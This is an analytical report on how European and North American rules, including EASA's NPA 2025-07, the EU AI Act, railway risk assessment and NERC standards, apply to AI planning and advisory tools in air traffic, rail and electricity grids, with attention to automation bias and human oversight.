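On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposal for rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The proposal is not yet binding. It covers Levels 1 and 2 and, according to EASA's consultation page, responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

Much of the proposal concerns learning assurance. Engineers normally assure aviation software by tracing each part of the code to a written requirement and testing it. This does not work for a neural network because its behaviour comes from numbers learned from data, and no line of its code corresponds to a rule such as "turn behind the slower aircraft". Under learning assurance, the developer instead provides evidence about the data, the training and the finished network's performance on cases that were not used in training.

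EASA told Halldale that developers would have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, keep training and test data independent, and monitor the system in service. A safety-related system could not keep learning in service. The developer would have to retrain it offline and introduce the new version as a controlled change. The proposal also limits, for now, how critical an AI system's function may be.

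EASA's proposal would not cover most of the optimisers described so far. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised learning, where software learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, where it looks for patterns without labels. EASA plans to add reinforcement learning, knowledge-based methods and generative AI later.

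Waller's November 2025 presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists "search and optimisation methods" under logic- and knowledge-based AI. EASA therefore counts a classical optimiser as AI, but has not yet proposed binding rules for it. The binding rules proposed so far would not cover any of Project Bluebird's agents, since they use rules, search, optimisation or reinforcement learning.

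In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that would extend its guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and facts) and Level 3, and took comments until 12 August. Concept papers are not law, but EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) notes that the agency has already applied them to individual projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for one product.

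The consultation on NPA 2025-07 has not yet led to any published changes. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had still not responded to them by 10 September. The second proposal, planned for 2026, had not appeared either. It matters more to air traffic companies because it will write the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the work, lists the regulations on air traffic services, controller licensing and ground equipment among those EASA intends to amend.

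### A tool that recommends conflict resolutions

A neural network trained on recorded traffic to recommend headings to en-route controllers would be Level 1B, because the controller decides whether to pass each heading to the pilot. The proposal covers its technique because the network learned from examples of what controllers did.

The supplier first has to work out what could happen if the tool gives bad advice. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a website for drone operators, describes five classes of hazard, from fatalities to no effect, and reports that the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic. A bad heading can lead to a collision only if the controller accepts it and neither the conflict alert nor the onboard collision-avoidance equipment prevents the collision. Whether the tool is in scope may therefore depend on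 how reliably the supplier assumes the controller will reject bad advice.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions under which the supplier has shown that the tool works and the company may use it. For example, it might cover sectors above 24,500 feet with up to 18 aircraft, working radar and no thunderstorms. The tool has to detect when it is outside this domain. If a nineteenth aircraft arrives and the tool stops giving advice, the controller loses its help when traffic is heaviest, so the company also has to plan and rehearse the handover.

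The domain needs to cover combinations of conditions as well as the range of each one. The recorded data may include many hours with 18 aircraft and many with strong winds, but none with both. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA sets objectives for this work but gives developers little guidance on methods. Two suppliers could define the same domain in different detail and both believe they had complied.

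If a radar records positions every five seconds, a conflict that lasts five minutes produces 60 nearly identical snapshots. A supplier who splits snapshots at random between training and testing will test the network mostly on near-copies of its training data. Assigning each whole day to either training or testing avoids this. A bigger difficulty is that recorded traffic contains very few dangerous encounters, because controllers prevent them. The supplier would have to simulate these encounters and provide evidence that the simulator is accurate.

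The tool must also explain its advice well enough for a controller to use it safely. A controller can compare an explanation such as "passes seven miles behind the other aircraft" with the radar screen. But if the advice and the explanation are both based on the same wrong aircraft position, the explanation will support the wrong heading, as the Delft experiment suggested.

The human-factors requirements include training, alerts, override and recovery. EASA's paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities includes a good question for applicants: "Is the expected human role realistic in normal and abnormal operations?" A supplier could answer it by planting unsafe headings in a simulator trial with working controllers and counting how many they accept. The paper doesn't call for such a trial or suggest a pass mark, so a supplier could probably answer with a training plan and a good usability score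 instead, neither of which shows whether controllers catch bad advice.

Once the tool is in use, the company would track measures such as how often controllers reject its advice. It would need to investigate both rises and falls in the rejection rate, since a fall may mean that controllers have stopped checking the advice.

### Rules that already apply to air traffic software

While the proposal is pending, Regulation (EU) 2017/373 still requires an air traffic service provider to assess the safety of any change to its equipment, procedures or staffing, and to notify its supervising authority. The authority can decide to review the change before it goes live. These requirements apply to classical optimisers and reinforcement learning as much as to any other software.

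Under Regulation (EU) 2023/1768, the approval that equipment needs depends on its function. Equipment that helps controllers keep aircraft apart needs a certificate from EASA. Flow management software needs only a statement of compliance, which the air traffic provider can issue. EASA's *NPA 2025-10* (2025) proposes updates to the technical specifications for both routes.

The conflict-resolution tool would probably need the certificate, while a European equivalent of SMART would take the less demanding route. This ranking is reasonable because bad flow planning threatens separation only by overloading the controller. But unless the authority chose to review the change, a provider could complete all the paperwork for a flow tool without anyone outside the company asking how often its forecasts lead to an overloaded sector.

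### The joint industry standard and the FAA's roadmap

Regulators usually leave detailed engineering methods to industry standards. EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, and its American counterpart SAE are preparing a standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for machine learning in safety-related aviation products. *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation* (Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, 2024) reported that the standard was still in development and covered only models that stop learning before use. EASA's September 2026 overview of its AI work does not mention a finished version.

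The standard would fill part of the gap that Werner describes, mainly on the technical side. Lanzi and colleagues argue that established safety methods are a poor fit for a tool that works with a person. These methods were developed for physical components that break at a measurable rate. A fault tree, for example, traces an accident back through combinations of failures, and it is poorly suited to representing a controller who checks less carefully because the tool has been right all week. They conclude that safety depends on the people, procedures and conditions around the AI as well as on the AI itself.

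In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, is a plan and creates no legal duties. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in use, from learning AI, which keeps changing. The FAA intends to start with lower-risk uses and build on existing safety methods and industry standards. The roadmap also warns against treating AI as if it were a person, because responsibility must stay with the people and companies that build and use it.

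The FAA's internal safety rules have more practical force. They require its air traffic organisation to assess the hazards of a change to the system before making it, and a separate FAA office oversees this. The assessments are normally internal documents, so the FAA may have met these requirements for SMART without publishing anything.

### How the AI Act divides the sectors

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its main duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Chapter III of the Act requires risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, logs, human oversight and accuracy. It treats the three sectors differently:

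| Sector | Provision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Annex III, point 2, on critical infrastructure | The duties apply directly to safety components used in managing and operating the supply |
| Railways | Annex I, section B, and Article 106 | Future railway specifications have to take the duties into account |
| Air traffic | Article 108 | Future aviation rules have to take the duties into account |

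Annex III also mentions road traffic, but not rail or air traffic. The EU instead changed the safety laws for those two sectors. The aviation entry in Annex I covers only drones and the equipment that controls them. Article 108 is broader and covers future rules on air traffic service providers and their equipment, which is why EASA is working on such rules.

The arrangement makes sense because aviation and rail already have safety authorities and approval procedures, and a second set of inspectors might contradict the first. It also means that AI-specific duties for air traffic tools will begin only when EASA's rules take effect. Railways appear to have no published proposal as detailed as EASA's.

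### When a planning tool counts as a safety component

To determine whether the high-risk duties apply to its planning tool, a grid company must first establish whether the tool is an AI system. The Act's definition depends on whether software infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as recommendations. It covers machine learning and logic-based methods, but the recitals (the explanatory text at the start of the law) exclude software that only follows rules written by people.

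The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines exclude some optimisation systems from the definition of an AI system, including those that speed up or approximate well-established optimisation methods. The guidelines are not binding, and they are in tension with EASA's view that search and optimisation are a kind of AI. A tool like GridOptions, which builds its plans from load flows and shortest paths, could plausibly be classified either way. A grid agent trained by reinforcement learning is clearly an AI system.

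Two tools could therefore propose the same switching plan to the same operator, with the Act applying to only one of them. Learned software has extra ways to fail, which justifies extra rules about data and training. But the case for rules on human oversight is just as strong for both tools, because an overloaded line is equally hard for an operator to spot whether learned software or a conventional algorithm caused it.

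The second question is whether the tool is a safety component. The Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. For critical infrastructure, the recitals describe safety components more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. Their examples are water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in data centres.

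Software that warns operators of an approaching blackout fits this description well. A tool that rearranges the grid to save money on redispatch fits less well, because the grid would still have its protection equipment if the tool gave a bad plan. That probably changes if operators use the same tool to restore N-1 security after losing a line. Companies will have to consider the tool's intended purpose, and a company that gradually starts using a cost-saving tool for emergencies may change its legal position without noticing.

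Systems are also exempt if they pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they only prepare material for a human assessment. The argument that a list of plans is just preparation seems weak when the list determines which plans the operator considers. A developer who relies on the exemption has to document the reasons.

Even if the tool is high-risk, no outside body has to approve it before use. For critical infrastructure, the Act lets the provider carry out its own conformity assessment. A grid company that develops a tool for its own control room is both the provider and the user, so it would assess its own tool. National authorities can demand the documents and act on violations.

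### Article 14 and automation bias

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It specifically mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output, particularly for systems that give people recommendations to decide on. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

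The provider, however, only has to enable people to "remain aware" of automation bias. A slide in a training course might be enough. There is little reason to expect awareness to solve the problem, since Strickland's participants knew that their aid was sometimes wrong and it still misled them.

A stricter reading relies on the word "effectively", since oversight that misses most bad plans is hardly effective. Article 9 also requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and a provider could include the share of bad plans that operators catch. Technical standards written to support the Act will probably decide which reading becomes normal practice, because a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply.

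The EU has also delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules. They were due to apply to systems in Annex III on 2 August 2026 and to products in Annex I a year later. The European Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, to reduce the regulatory burden on companies and public bodies. The Council gave its final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to a report on medicines regulation by the software company IntuitionLabs.

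Grid companies therefore have another year before these duties apply to them, and some tools may be exempt for longer. Under the Act's transitional rules, a system already in use when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. Retraining a grid agent on a new network might count as a significant change, so a company already using a tool in its control room before December 2027 has a small incentive to describe its updates as minor.

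### Railway risk assessment

Regulation (EU) 402/2013 sets a common method for assessing risk when a railway makes a technical, operational or organisational change. It contains nothing specific to AI. The company making the change first decides whether it affects safety and, if it does, whether it is significant. It uses expert judgement on six criteria:

- how bad a credible worst case would be, taking into account safety barriers outside the system
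- how novel the change is
- how complex it is
- how easily the company can monitor it and step in
- how easily the company can go back to the old system
- whether recent smaller changes add up to something significant

A new dispatching optimiser does well on the first criterion because interlocking, an outside barrier, stops most bad plans from causing a collision. It is also usually reversible, provided dispatchers stay in practice. A neural network would do worse on novelty and complexity. Two competent companies could judge the same tool differently.

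If the change is significant, the company identifies the hazards and shows that it has controlled each of them, and an independent assessment body reviews the work. Otherwise, the company records why it judged the change not significant, and no independent assessment follows. If the company overlooks harms that interlocking does not prevent, such as overcrowded platforms, it may wrongly judge a change not significant and so avoid independent assessment.

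The method gives the company three ways to show that a risk is acceptable. It can follow a recognised code of practice, compare the system with a similar one already in use, or estimate the risk explicitly. Few recognised codes cover dispatching by machine learning. Comparison looks more promising because a railway could compare the optimiser with its present dispatchers, though it would need to know how often they strand a train in a tunnel or overlook a track worker's protection.

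An explicit risk estimate can use the targets the EU added for technical systems in 2015. A function whose failure could lead directly to an accident with many deaths should fail no more than about once in a billion operating hours. This target does not normally apply to a dispatching tool, but it may become relevant where staff have to bypass the interlocking and use the tool's plan to decide which train to send first.

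The railway software standard EN 50716, published in 2023 to replace EN 50128, grades software by safety integrity level. Functions such as interlocking typically need level 4, the highest, while a planning tool usually needs only "basic integrity". EN 50128 had advised against using AI to correct faults in software at levels 1 to 4. A railway can therefore avoid the strictest requirements for a learned optimiser by keeping it out of the interlocking. This is also good engineering, but certifying the signalling does not show that the optimiser produces good plans.

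### Grid rules in North America and Europe

NERC's mandatory reliability standards for the North American grid mostly concern results. Grid operators have to stay within limits and check the state of the system at least every 30 minutes. If an operator carries out a switching action that breaks a limit, the company has violated the standard, even if an optimiser recommended the action.

The standard TOP-010 directly addresses a failure from the 2003 blackout by requiring companies to have a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm software fails. Companies must also have a procedure for the quality of the analysis behind their real-time assessments, including a way to show that quality to operators. A company could sensibly apply both requirements to an optimiser, although the standard was written for alarms and assessments.

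NERC has mainly issued advice on AI, including a 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. The white paper discusses how such tools could support operators and what could go wrong, but it imposes no duties. NERC's cybersecurity standards may have a more immediate effect, since they restrict access to critical control systems and require companies to manage changes to those systems. Companies may find it hard to meet these standards with a tool that needs frequent updates or runs on a supplier's servers.

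In Europe, Regulation (EU) 2017/1485 requires transmission system operators (TSOs) to keep the grid N-1 secure, meaning that it can withstand the loss of any single component, and to train and certify their control-room staff. These duties apply regardless of how the TSO made its plan. They protect customers against a tool that overloads lines, but only if the TSO's own security analysis detects the overload. They do not require anyone to check whether the tool has made control-room staff worse at noticing problems that the analysis leaves out.

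### Should advisory tools face lighter rules?

Some regulators and developers hold that a tool that only gives advice needs less evidence, because a person makes the decision. EASA's levels partly reflect this idea, as does the AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks. The idea has merit, because an operator can ignore advice but may have no time to reverse an action. Strict rules can also reduce safety if they keep out tools that would help, leaving operators with worse forecasts and fewer options. Even an imperfect aid can reduce errors overall, as one did in Strickland's experiment.

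Others object that this credits the human with an unproven ability to catch errors. EASA itself warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers, but also that AI should meet the same certification standards as any other aviation system. It does not accept human decision-making as a reason to relax those standards. In a joint paper, *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), the ECA and the international pilots' federation call for humans to keep full accountability. Pilots have an interest in strict certification, because lighter rules would leave them answering for the software's mistakes.

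The reliability required of the tool can vary greatly with what is assumed about the human operator. Suppose a regulator allows one unsafe instruction to reach a pilot per 100,000 hours of use, and the tool makes 20 recommendations an hour.

| Unsafe advice the controller catches | Unsafe advice the tool may give |
|---|---|
| 99% | Once in 1,000 hours, or 1 in 20,000 recommendations |
| 73% | Once in 27,000 hours, or 1 in 540,000 recommendations |
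| None | Once in 100,000 hours, or 1 in 2 million recommendations |

The 73% comes from Strickland's experiment and is only an example. But a supplier who assumes 99% when the true rate is 73% will let through 27 times as many unsafe instructions as the regulator intended.

EASA applies a more useful distinction to AI tools that approved organisations use in their own work. A tool needs qualification, EASA's term for formal approval, if people rely on its output without full and independent verification, but it may not need qualification if someone verifies the output in that way. A controller's quick look at a recommended heading does not meet that standard, nor does a dispatcher's approval of a plan with three minutes to spare. A planner who reruns the whole plan in a separate simulator comes much closer, at least for the limits that the simulator covers.

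Under this principle, only some of the advisory planning tools at a given EASA level would qualify for lighter rules. A tool that produces next-day switching plans could qualify if each plan were checked with a separate load-flow calculation and an operator had an hour to question the forecast. A tool that advises controllers on conflicts two minutes away should have to meet nearly the same standard as one that acts by itself, unless its supplier can show from trials with planted errors that controllers catch enough of its bad advice.
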